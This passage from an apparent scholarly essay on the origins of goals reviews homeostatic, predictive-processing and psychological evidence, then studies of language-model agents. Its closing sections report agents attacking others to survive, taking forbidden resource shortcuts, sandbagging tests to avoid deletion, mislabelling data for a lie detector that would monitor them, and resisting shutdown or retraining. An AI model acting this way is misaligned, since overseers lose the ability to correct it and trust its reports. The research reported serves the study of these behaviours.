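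But bodily set points don't explain all of a person's goals. Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that keeps the occupant fed and watered. Her bodily variables all stay at their set points, yet she would probably leave. Inherited set points for company and novelty, which are plausible in a social animal, could explain why she would leave, but not why she would want to see a particular friend, since no gene specifies that friend.

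Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that repetition makes a prediction more precise. On that view, after ten years of Friday dinners with him, the woman would need no higher goal to feel that a Friday without him is wrong. However, suppose he has also been twenty minutes late every Friday. Repetition has made his lateness as predictable as his company, but she would be pleased if he came on time and wouldn't try to make him late.

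The chain could also end in her identity as a loyal friend, the outermost control loop in *On Goal-Models*. An identity can stay at the top because people avoid evidence against it, much as the woman avoids the empty chair by moving to the bar. This explains why she keeps the identity, but not how she got it. People also lose some identities, as the maths whiz did.

Gershman ends the chain with a rule about the agent's own learning, which favours goals that should turn out better than the agent estimates. He acknowledges that any principle for choosing objectives seems to be a higher-order objective, which would leave the original problem unsolved. He answers that an ordinary reward can be defined without reference to any feature of the agent, whereas his rule depends on the agent's own estimates.

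This is a real difference, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. The estimates are the agent's own, but the instruction to seek goals that beat them is the same for every agent that has the rule. Somebody or something still had to install that instruction, and the rule doesn't explain why the agent seeks positive surprises at all.

If the agent could also choose the top rule, it could choose one that any outcome would satisfy. Gershman describes learning systems that adjust their own measure of success. Their designers usually tie that measure to performance on some outside task, to keep the system from giving every output the maximum reward.

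In each case, then, the chain ends in something other than a mismatch. The highest reference state needs a cause, but that cause need not be another goal, so the regress is less troubling than it first appears. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept much of this when they describe how to test their theory. They would first specify an organism's body and surroundings, which give it initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, and then derive everything else from its attempts to reduce prediction error.

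### What a mismatch can contribute

Mismatch theorists can best answer by distinguishing what activates a goal from what gives it its content. The empty chair explains why the woman phones at half past seven and not at noon, even if it doesn't explain why she values the friendship.

They can add that repeated mismatches may create new reference states, much as the small child in Schroeder's example came to want its mother's presence. If the friend keeps failing to come, and the woman feels less lonely each time she calls her sister, she may come to want the calls for their own sake. But she would acquire this goal because loneliness already mattered to her, whereas the waiter has seen just as many empty chairs without acquiring a new goal.

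A mismatch may also contain too little information to specify a goal. In *Predictive Processing* (2020), Colin Klein compares an error signal to a fussy toddler at teatime, who refuses kiwi, then a toasted sandwich, then Vegemite. The parent learns from each refusal that the toddler is still dissatisfied, but not what would help. A richer signal could give the size and direction of the error, but Klein, who is writing about perception, argues that such a signal needs as much information as a full description of what is there. Something similar holds for goals. If a thermostat registers 17 degrees and an error of three degrees too cold, we can work out that its goal is 20, but only because somebody had already set the dial.

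The rival theories also depend on mismatches. A bodily need produces no active goal until something registers that it is unmet. A person breathing pure nitrogen is dangerously short of oxygen but may feel no urge to find air, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which her lungs are still removing. She can lose consciousness without trying to leave the room.

The same is true of many instructions. If a manager tells a software agent to keep a website online but the agent never checks the site, the site can be down for a week while the instruction stays unchanged in the agent's memory. Some trained behaviour, such as the robot's left turn at the fork, doesn't require a check. But if someone moves the exit, the robot will keep turning left, whereas an agent that registers that it hasn't reached the exit can look for another way out.

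Van de Cruys and colleagues also object that explaining behavior by desire can be circular. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains very little. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to a theorist who says the woman went to the restaurant because she wanted company. She may well have wanted it, but we would still need to know how she came to want it and what made her act on it that evening.

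### An agent with only a predictive model

An agent with only a predictive model could help settle the dispute. If it formed stable aims that nobody could trace to built-in preferences or a training reward, that would be good evidence that mismatches can create goals. If such agents formed aims only after a designer added a preference, the critics' position would be much stronger.

Noor Sajid and colleagues came close to running this test in *Active inference* (2019). Their agents crossed a frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. An agent that preferred the Frisbee reached it on almost every attempt. An agent with no preferences reached it half the time and fell into the hole the other half, because it could work out both locations from finding either one. Once such an agent has nothing left to learn, its behaviour no longer has a purpose.

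The researchers then let agents learn preferences from frequency, as the imagined diner in Italy did with spaghetti. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes, the hole, the Frisbee and neither, so that it has no preference among them. If it falls into the hole five times, the hole's count rises to 6 out of 8, and its preferred probability rises from 0.33 to 0.75. Some agents kept falling into the hole and came to seek it, while others came to seek the Frisbee in the same way. When an agent could learn about the lake as well as its own preferences, it explored at first, but after five attempts it went straight to the hole.

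Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tried a similar method with neural networks that had learned to predict what they would see. In a simulated room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents began with no preferences and came to prefer looking at the walls. Those that started next to a wall stayed there, which is worryingly similar to sitting in a dark room. On a larger frozen lake whose layout changed at every step, agents learned to go directly to one of two places, whatever the layout. When the researchers removed the accumulated counts, the agents kept exploring.

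Nobody told these agents to seek walls, so the content of their goals came from experience. But the designers had built in a rule that turns frequent outcomes into preferred ones, and a planner that pursues them. They had also rewarded novelty while training the networks, though that probably doesn't explain why the agents preferred grey walls. The experiments show that an agent can acquire a goal nobody chose for it, but not that prediction alone can turn an outcome into a goal.

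*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that starts with no notion of its goals, observes its own behaviour, and works out what it could be trying to achieve. The paper also describes a design that lets the agent adopt such a goal and change its behaviour to suit it. But the agent must already be acting before it can observe itself, and if it is following rules its programmers wrote, it may be discovering its programmers' goal.

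A cleaner test would leave out any rule for forming preferences. Researchers would train a network only to predict, let its predictions guide its actions, and then disturb it to see whether it kept returning to the same outcome by new routes. To avoid mistaking a stable forecast for a goal, they would also check whether it continued to seek that outcome after learning to expect a different one, as the agent in the all-blue world still preferred red.

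Some rule would still have to connect the network's predictions to its actions, and a critic could call that rule a built-in preference. If the critic would say this about any rule, the claim that mismatches presuppose goals is a matter of definition, and no experiment could count against it. The researchers would also have to choose the training data carefully, because a network trained on recordings of people would learn to predict people pursuing their goals. If it then acted on those predictions, its aims could have come from those people.

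## Evidence from humans and other animals

Psychologists cannot raise a person who predicts things but wants nothing, so they have spent a century testing a simpler claim, that people and animals act to reduce tension. They have interrupted people's work, asked students to argue against their own interests, and offered rats electrical brain stimulation instead of food.

### Interrupted tasks

Lewin held that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries the intention out. Two of his students, Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina, tested this in the 1920s by giving people a series of small tasks and interrupting some of them. Such a tension should keep the unfinished tasks in people's minds and draw people back to them. Zeigarnik reported that people remembered more of the interrupted tasks than of the finished ones, and Ovsiankina reported that people resumed the interrupted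 ones without being asked.

Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, combined the results of 59 publications that used this method and found no overall memory advantage for interrupted tasks. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one. Zeigarnik's 32 participants had recalled 1.61 by the same measure. She reported 1.90 because she calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios, which can inflate the result. For example, if one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four and eight, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, although together they recalled twelve of each.

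The ratio was 1.07 when experimenters kept the atmosphere relaxed and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as something like an intelligence test. Lewin's theory would more naturally predict the opposite, since people taking a test should be more intent on finishing. But they may prefer not to remember what they failed to finish, which could hide an effect of tension on memory.

The evidence that people resume interrupted tasks is stronger. Across 21 publications, they did so about 67 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from 36 per cent, in a 1955 study of 224 children with and without mental disabilities, to 100 per cent, in a 1953 study of 20 students with a puzzle. In the largest study, 74 per cent of 875 people went back to an online game. The average is only a rough guide, however. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50 per cent, but it is hard to say what the chance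 rate should be. Some experimenters left people alone with the task and waited, while others tried to move them on to something new and recorded whether they resisted. A bored person might also pick up a puzzle that she had never started.

Resumption matters more to Lewin's theory than memory does, because he proposed the tension to explain action. The missing memory effect counts against the narrower claim that tension keeps an unfinished task easy to recall consciously. In a 1969 study, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, went back to an interrupted puzzle that they could not remember, although they had twenty minutes to fill and may have been bored. Other experiments support Lewin's idea that another action can substitute for finishing a task, as when a person stops noticing mailboxes once a friend has posted her letter. The more a new task resembled the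 interrupted one, the less often people returned to the old one.

The rate at which people resume interrupted tasks fits three explanations. Leaving a task unfinished may create a tension that feels bad. Some recent theorists propose instead that the intention stays slightly active in memory, and that seeing the half-built jigsaw is enough to trigger it. A control theorist could say that the person still has a reference state and still perceives a gap. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people resume a task because leaving it unfinished feels bad. The experimenter also chose the task, so the content of the goal came from outside the person, whatever made the goal persist.

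In 1982 Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala interrupted 40 students who were working on a jigsaw puzzle. Only some had been told beforehand that they would be paid for taking part, and those students resumed the puzzle noticeably less often. Both groups had the same unfinished puzzle, so its incompleteness alone can't explain the difference. McGraw and Fiala thought that the money had replaced the goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part, which the students had already achieved. This explanation agrees with Lewin's view that an intention gets its strength from the needs behind it. The result counts against any theory in which leaving a task unfinished is enough to make people want to return to it, though one study of 40 people is weak evidence.

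### Arguing for higher fees

Festinger's theory of dissonance concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In his best-known experiment, published with James Carlsmith in 1959, people did a boring task and then told the next participant that it was interesting. Those who received $1 for this lie later rated the task as more interesting than those who received $20 did. Festinger argued that $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify the lie, so the people who received it reduced the conflict by changing their opinion of the task. Later experimenters varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, on the theory that people who could have refused cannot blame anyone else for what they did.

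*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 1983 experiment of this kind. The original had ten people in each condition and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The replication recruited 4,898 people, nearly all of them students, through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. The experimenter reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a future committee. The main analysis included 3,822 people after exclusions.

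| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Change in support for the policy (9-point scale) | Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Students who had a choice felt freer, but their opinions moved no further than those of students who had no choice. Arguing for the policy moved opinion about half a point more than writing about something else did, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

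Writing against their own views also made students more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would expect. But it is doubtful that they changed their minds to get rid of the discomfort. Among students who freely argued for the policy, those who reported more discomfort supported it less afterwards. However, students described their feelings after giving their opinion, so those who had already resolved the conflict may have remembered less of it. Vaidis and colleagues also take seriously a simpler explanation for the change in opinion, which is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may come to find some of them convincing, even without any tension.

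Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected to the replication because students in the "no choice" condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in that condition and still reported support for the theory. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student felt rather than by assigned condition. Only students who felt free had moved towards the view they argued for. This fits the original theory, but a strong dislike of fee increases might make a student both feel pushed into writing and keep their original view, so feeling free may not have caused the change.

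Sleegers and colleagues also worry that the theory's defenders can too easily explain away failed predictions. If people don't change their opinion, a defender can say that those people decided the issue was trivial or blamed their discomfort on something else.

Eddie Harmon-Jones had earlier reported the whole sequence that the theory requires. People felt worse after freely choosing to write something they disagreed with than after being told to, and the bad feeling eased once they changed their attitude. But his two experiments had only 20 and 52 participants, and most earlier studies of this type had fewer than 25 people in each condition. Evidence from outside the laboratory is no stronger. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, reviews research on student fraternities in which humiliating initiations did not predict greater loyalty to the group. It adds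 that cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy.

Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, conclude that psychologists should revise the method but need not abandon the theory. That seems right, since the method was one of several. But dissonance looked like the clearest case of tension giving people a new goal, and the best evidence now supports only the first part of that account, that conflict makes people uncomfortable. It is much less certain that the discomfort then motivates them.

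### Saccharin, electric current and puzzles

Animal experiments had challenged Hull's theory much earlier. Hull held that an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces a drive. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby rewarded hungry rats with saccharin. The rats learned to work for it, although it did not reduce their need for food.

Hungry rats kept working for saccharin even when its sweetness repeatedly came without nourishment. If they had learned to value sweetness because it had so often come with food, as a follower of Hull could argue, saccharin should have lost its appeal. But nourishment still matters. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone made animals prefer and consume a solution but, unlike with sugar, they did not work harder for it over time.

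The reverse experiment gives nourishment without taste. *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes a 1988 study in which rats drank a flavoured solution while a carbohydrate flowed directly into their stomachs. They developed a 96 per cent preference for that flavour, and in this and a later study the preference lasted through 4 to 40 days of tests without the carbohydrate. Yet these rats had as much ordinary food as they wanted, so they had no hunger to reduce.

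This is easy to explain in evolutionary terms, because an animal that learns where to find calories before it is starving has an advantage over one that waits. It is harder to explain with the simplest form of homeostatic reinforcement learning, which predicts that food will punish an animal already at its set point. Defenders of that model would have to say that a well-fed rat is preparing for future hunger.

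Electrical stimulation of the brain was a more direct challenge. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could press a pedal to send a current through fine wires in their brains for up to half a second. Once used to the box, a rat pressed the pedal about five times an hour without current, but at least 200 times an hour with it, and as often as 7,000 times when the wire was in certain places. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

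Followers of Hull thought of a drive as strong stimulation reaching the brain, and of reward as a reduction in that stimulation. Olds's rats, however, pressed a pedal to add stimulation by sending electric current into their brains. Of the 76 brain sites his group tested, rats sought the current at 36 and avoided it at only 11. Well-fed rats also crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks to get to the pedal, and they tolerated far stronger shocks than hungry rats did for food.

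The rats had learned where the current was and were going to get it, rather than being forced by each burst to press again. Researchers tested this by making rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. A rat's first run of the day came before it had received any current that day, so the current could not have been forcing it to run. This run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days.

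This is about as pure a case of external supply as an animal can provide. The experimenter supplied a reward, and the rat acquired a goal that met no bodily need. Evolution explains why rats have circuits that can do this, but not why these rats ran to a pedal. A mismatch may still be involved, between what the rat predicted and what it got, though this is not the kind Hull had in mind. Current at many of these sites directly or indirectly excites dopamine-releasing neurons, which normally fire more when things go better than the animal predicted. Food stops producing this extra firing once a rat learns to expect it, but the current may produce it every time.

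At about the same time, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys repeatedly took them apart, and got better at it, with no food or other reward. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, trace the phrase "intrinsic reward" to this kind of observation. The monkeys performed worse when Harlow's group later rewarded them with food, somewhat as students were less likely to go back to their jigsaw after being paid.

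Harlow suggested that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things that, unlike Hull's drives, doesn't come from a bodily shortage. A feedback loop can describe what the monkey does with each hasp, but it doesn't explain why the monkey starts the puzzle, since it could avoid locked hasps by leaving the puzzle alone. Van de Cruys's proposal that falling prediction error feels good fits better, because a monkey that half understands a puzzle still has plenty of prediction error it can reduce. The idea that natural selection favoured curious animals also fits better. Both may be true, since Van de Cruys's proposal concerns the mechanism of curiosity and natural selection concerns its origin.

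### From push to pull

These findings led psychologists such as Robert Bolles, Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates to incentive theories of motivation, in which an animal acts mainly because something attracts it, and a bodily need changes how attractive that thing is. Hull's formula already included incentives, as the term K, but he treated them as strengthening a response. In the newer theories, a sight or smell that predicts food becomes attractive in itself, and the animal can approach it in whatever way the situation allows.

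Hunger and thirst change which liquid rats find worth pressing a bar for, as these theories suggest. In *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, Beck and Ellis report that in the earliest part of the sessions, hungry rats pressed an average of 27.9 times for a strong sugar solution and 7.8 times for water. Thirst instead made water more rewarding.

In its simplest form, the pull of an outcome is κ × r, where r is the value the animal has learned to expect from the outcome and κ depends on its bodily state. If r is 4 for food, and κ is 2 for a hungry rat and 0.5 for a full one, the pull of food is 8 for the hungry rat and 2 for the full one. The full rat may still eat if no available option has a stronger pull, which explains why people eat cake when they are no longer hungry.

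But multiplication can't fully explain how need changes value. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them severely short of sodium. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new condition. If the salt had been worth −3, doubling that value would have made it −6, and the rats should have fled faster. The need must have shifted the value, for example by adding 8 to make it 5.

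Hull's theory can't explain this, because salt had never reduced a drive in these rats. The experiment is strong evidence for survival theories, since a bodily need changed what the rats sought without their learning anything new about rewards. But they approached a lever, which they connected with salt only because the experimenters had paired the two.

A need is not enough to produce a goal either. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them. They still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues, so they seem to like it. Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that liking something and wanting it depend on partly separate brain systems. The starving rats have a very large discrepancy but no active goal.

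Much of the older view survives, but not its claim that only a reduction in drive can be rewarding. Hunger and thirst determine much of what animals seek, and relief from pain is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin's model keeps Hull's link between need and reward.

### Looking for something to do

Children often open new gaps when they have nothing to gain, so closing gaps cannot be all that people want. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, which Molinaro and Collins summarise, children who had to fetch an item from across a room did so efficiently. When an adult asked them to do the same thing as a game, they added needless steps, such as following a pattern on the floor.

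These children knew the short route, since they took it when they only had to fetch. A child following a pattern has given herself a second goal, and every misplaced foot is a discrepancy she has to correct. Feedback explains how she stays on the pattern, but Bandura's account, in which people first create a discrepancy and then reduce it, better explains why she follows it at all. The adult's suggestion to play also came from outside, but it did not specify the game.

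Adults choosing what to learn also tend to prefer tasks they have not yet mastered. In a 2021 study, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people divide their time between several games that involved guessing what cartoon monsters like to eat. Some games were easy, others were harder, and one was unlearnable because the answers were random. Staying with the easiest game would have minimized errors, and staying with the random one would have maximized them. People tended to leave games that had become too easy, and the models that best predicted their choices used both their recent improvement and their accuracy.

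This supports theories in which agents seek errors they can reduce. It also fits Gershman's model, since people who are improving keep doing better than their old estimates. But it fits a simpler explanation too, that people who want to master a game will practise one they are getting better at, whether or not they care about prediction errors. Improvement also isn't the only thing that guides people's choices. Molinaro and Collins cite several studies in which people tended to return to tasks they had already succeeded at.

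Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. Their happiness depended on what they had recently expected and on how far the results exceeded or fell short of it, with older rounds counting for less. Total winnings did not explain their answers. The same pattern appeared in data from 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

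Suppose a woman takes a gamble with an even chance of £10 or nothing. She expects £5 on average, so if she wins, her prediction error is +5. If she had accepted a guaranteed £10 instead, she would have been just as rich, but the error would have been zero. If each round counts for 0.6 as much as the one after it, then three rounds later her win adds only as much to her happiness as a new error of 5 × 0.6³, or about 1.1, so she needs more good surprises to stay happy.

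In Rutledge's model, expecting a good result raises happiness before the result is known, so a person who always expects the worst in order to be pleasantly surprised gives up some of that earlier pleasure. In any case, a good surprise about money is good only because people already want money. The participants brought that goal to the laboratory, and the prediction errors measured how well they were doing at it.

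## Evidence from trained language models

Psychologists can rarely watch a goal form, because people come to the laboratory with most of their goals already in place. With language models, researchers can change the instruction, the training text or the rewards and see which change alters what the model pursues. So far, external supply best describes where these models' goals come from. The instruction usually sets the immediate goal, and much of the rest seems to come from human text and later training. Mismatches keep an agent working on its goal, but these differ from the mismatches that developers train the model to reduce.

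### The error that trains the model

Developers first train a language model by reducing its prediction error, so it is tempting to infer that the finished model acts to reduce prediction error, as brains do in predictive processing. A single word shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a training text reads "The waiter took away the second menu", and the model has got as far as "second". To keep the arithmetic short, let it consider only three next words:

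| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| plate | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |
| menu | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |

The loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. The model calculates its probabilities from a score for each word. With a step size of 1, the training program raises the score of "menu" by one minus its probability and lowers every other word's score by that word's own probability. The loss for "menu" then falls to 0.78. In a real model, the program instead makes much smaller changes to the weights, the adjustable numbers that produce the scores.

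When the trained model writes for a user, software picks one of the likely next words, such as "plate", and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. There is no correct next word to compare it with, so the software calculates no loss and the weights don't change. In Dretske's terms, the training error is a structuring cause of what the model writes, because it explains why the model has these weights. It is not a triggering cause, whereas hunger is one when a rat presses a lever.

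Language models are first trained to predict text that people have already written. A model cannot make that text more predictable, so learning to steer its own writing towards whatever is easiest to predict would not lower its loss. When the model is later trained by reward, its own words affect its score, but that score usually measures success at a task rather than accurate prediction.

### The error that keeps an agent working

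An agent built on the same model can respond to a discrepancy while it works. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a goal g in ordinary language and chooses each action by

aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ, g),

where Hₜ is the history of what it has observed and done so far, and π is its policy.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make all twelve of a program's tests pass. The agent runs them and one fails. The software returns this result as a line of text, which is added to the history. The model rewrites a function, runs the tests again, and stops when all twelve pass. Miller, Galanter and Pribram's carpenter follows much the same loop when he checks a nail, hammers it, and checks again until it is flush.

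The reference state is twelve passing tests and the perceived state is eleven. Even if the model predicted the failure with near certainty, leaving almost no prediction error, it will still rewrite the function. If the user had asked for a test that exposes a bug, the same failure would have ended the work. The agent keeps going because the two states differ, and the user's instruction determines which state counts as finished.

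The instruction alone isn't quite enough, though. A model trained only to predict text might answer a request with three more requests, as if continuing a list. Developers have to train it to carry out requests, which disposes it to hold the instruction fixed and change the program.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store goals from systems that only appear to have them. The simplest intervention here is to edit the instruction. If the user changes "all twelve" to "the first ten" and the agent stops at ten, the goal was in the instruction. A goal that persisted after every such edit would have to be stored elsewhere, such as in the agent's notes or the model's weights.

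### Agents left without a task

Removing the task altogether is a more drastic edit. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) put ten models, mostly small or older ones, into simulated public-service offices. Each office was a folder of records containing problems that needed attention, such as overdue reviews and missing data. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want", a statement that there was no assigned task, or an invitation to explore and decide what to do.

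The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. In about 80 per cent, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary, the agents produced something in 86 per cent of runs, although they read the records in only half.

Across nine of the ten models, the agents named at least one of the problems in 72 per cent of their runs without a task but worked on one in only 4.3 per cent. They resembled Locke's contented poor man in noticing that something was wrong and doing nothing about it. This counts against the idea that noticing a mismatch is enough to produce a goal. The results also show no sign of a general drive to be active.

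In some runs, the agents may simply have been inactive because they lacked instructions. They had no way to contact a user, and in about a third of the runs they said they needed an instruction. More capable models may need less instruction. When prompted to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, while the models from the main experiment stayed nearly as inactive as before.

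In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading 2025 models three times each. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to do what it wanted. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent designed an ant-inspired route-finding algorithm and spent its last cycle looking for bugs in it. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature every time. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

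All the models had the same prompt, so these differences came from the models. Szeider attributes the self-examination to human-written training text. That text plausibly explains the ideas, but probably not the differences between models, since they all learned from a great deal of human writing. Later training seems to better explain why o3 makes things when nobody has asked it to.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the liveliest agents. Thirteen copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Whenever an agent stopped, software prompted it to continue. The island and the agent's working memory reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes.

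The agents built towers, spelled out words in cubes and bowled with the rock. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, each time choosing a shape that was missing from its list of earlier ones. Another had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", but then checked and found that it had caught each cube before the cube flew anywhere. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, which makes it a clear example of Bandura's idea that agents create their own discrepancies.

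A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, but nobody told the agents to juggle or bowl. Those activities came from human culture, as did the constellation Orion, which one agent laid out in cubes. The agents may have been playing a character who would do such things. The description alone wasn't enough, since agents based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had it too and scored only about a fifth as high on measures of play over the first ten hours.

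Other long-running agents are harder to interpret because of how their designers built them. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the agent sets its own tasks because its loop includes a step for that. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that exchanged messages with people and each other on Discord, a chat service. Their original prompt said they had no independent goals. The agents came to start most of their messages themselves, but during the run the researchers deleted that prompt, reorganised the agents' sessions and gave each agent an income of $15 a day. An otherwise identical group that kept the old prompt would have shown how much the deletion contributed.

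### Do models have stable preferences?

A model may have preferences that it doesn't act on when left alone. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models of different sizes by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the wording changed. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices among three outcomes would be circular 25 per cent of the time, but those of the largest models were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

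This is good evidence that larger models rank outcomes consistently, but it doesn't show whether they pursue the outcomes they rank highly. An estate agent can rank houses without wanting to live in any of them, and a model that had learned a consistent picture of what people value would also avoid circular rankings. The format also forces the model to choose one of the options. To test for pursuit, researchers would have to give the same models the means to bring about an outcome they prefer, without asking them to, and see whether they used it.

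### Survival in simulated worlds

Survival-like behaviour has at least four possible explanations, which predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| An aim learned from reward | Different rewards in training |
| A character imitated from human text | A different story about who the agent is and where |
| A means to an assigned task | Making the behaviour useless for the task |
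| A drive of the model's own | Different consequences for the model, with the same task |

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a grid world where they used energy with every step and died when they ran out. The researchers explained the rules in the prompt, including that an agent could kill another and take its energy, but did not tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents began side by side with little energy and no food available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent.

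The researchers then added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the drop fits imitation at least as well, because the sentence changed the story but not the energy rules. Drexler expects survival patterns learned from human writing to depend on context in this way. The test can't distinguish the two explanations, because a person with a real will to live would also relax on hearing that it was only a game. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

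In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill them. GPT-4o complied in a third of trials, but in every trial when the path was safe. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always complied. Refusals look like self-preservation, but an agent might also refuse because it expects to die before reaching the treasure.

Some prompts strongly encourage a model to write a survival story. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) has the model give both "superficial thoughts" for users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. In thrillers, a character's hidden thoughts often reveal a secret motive, so this format may lead the model to supply one, such as a wish to survive.

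*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ordinary office work instead. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It may scale the service down or request more money, but it must not take credits from another team. There were seven such tasks, each in eight versions, and ten models tried every version three times. The agents took the prohibited shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

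When the permitted route worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the researchers blocked the permitted route, agents took it in 37. Warnings that the agent's own existence was at stake lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points. In the most informative comparison, both versions allowed the shortcut, and agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task. These results strongly favour the explanation that agents sought resources as a means to an assigned goal, and give no support to a drive for resources or survival.

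Some models also resist being shut down, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet show whether they do so from a strategic motive or because of simpler patterns that the test scenarios trigger.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, changed who bears the cost of a decision. They gave 15 models decisions about themselves in 6,944 simulated episodes, and counted an agent as self-preserving if it tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own removal, restriction or retraining. This happened in 26.4 per cent of episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their matched pairs keep the decision the same and change what depends on it:

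| Behaviour | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels data for training a lie detector | 21%, if it will monitor the agent | 7%, if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Fails a knowledge test on purpose | 24%, if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5%, if the score has no such consequence |
| Resists deleting its own memory | 10%, if only the agent loses by it | 54%, if a free clinic's only notes are in it |
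| Resists a cost cut | 51%, if it removes the agent | 64%, if it removes an ordinary tool |

In the first two pairs, agents behaved worse when the result would affect them, which an assigned task doesn't explain. In the other two, they protected useful things at least as readily as themselves. The reasons agents gave for resisting also responded to different changes. When the penalty was restriction instead of deletion, resistance citing the agent's own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes, while resistance citing the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, resistance citing the task fell by about half, while resistance citing the agent's fate didn't change.

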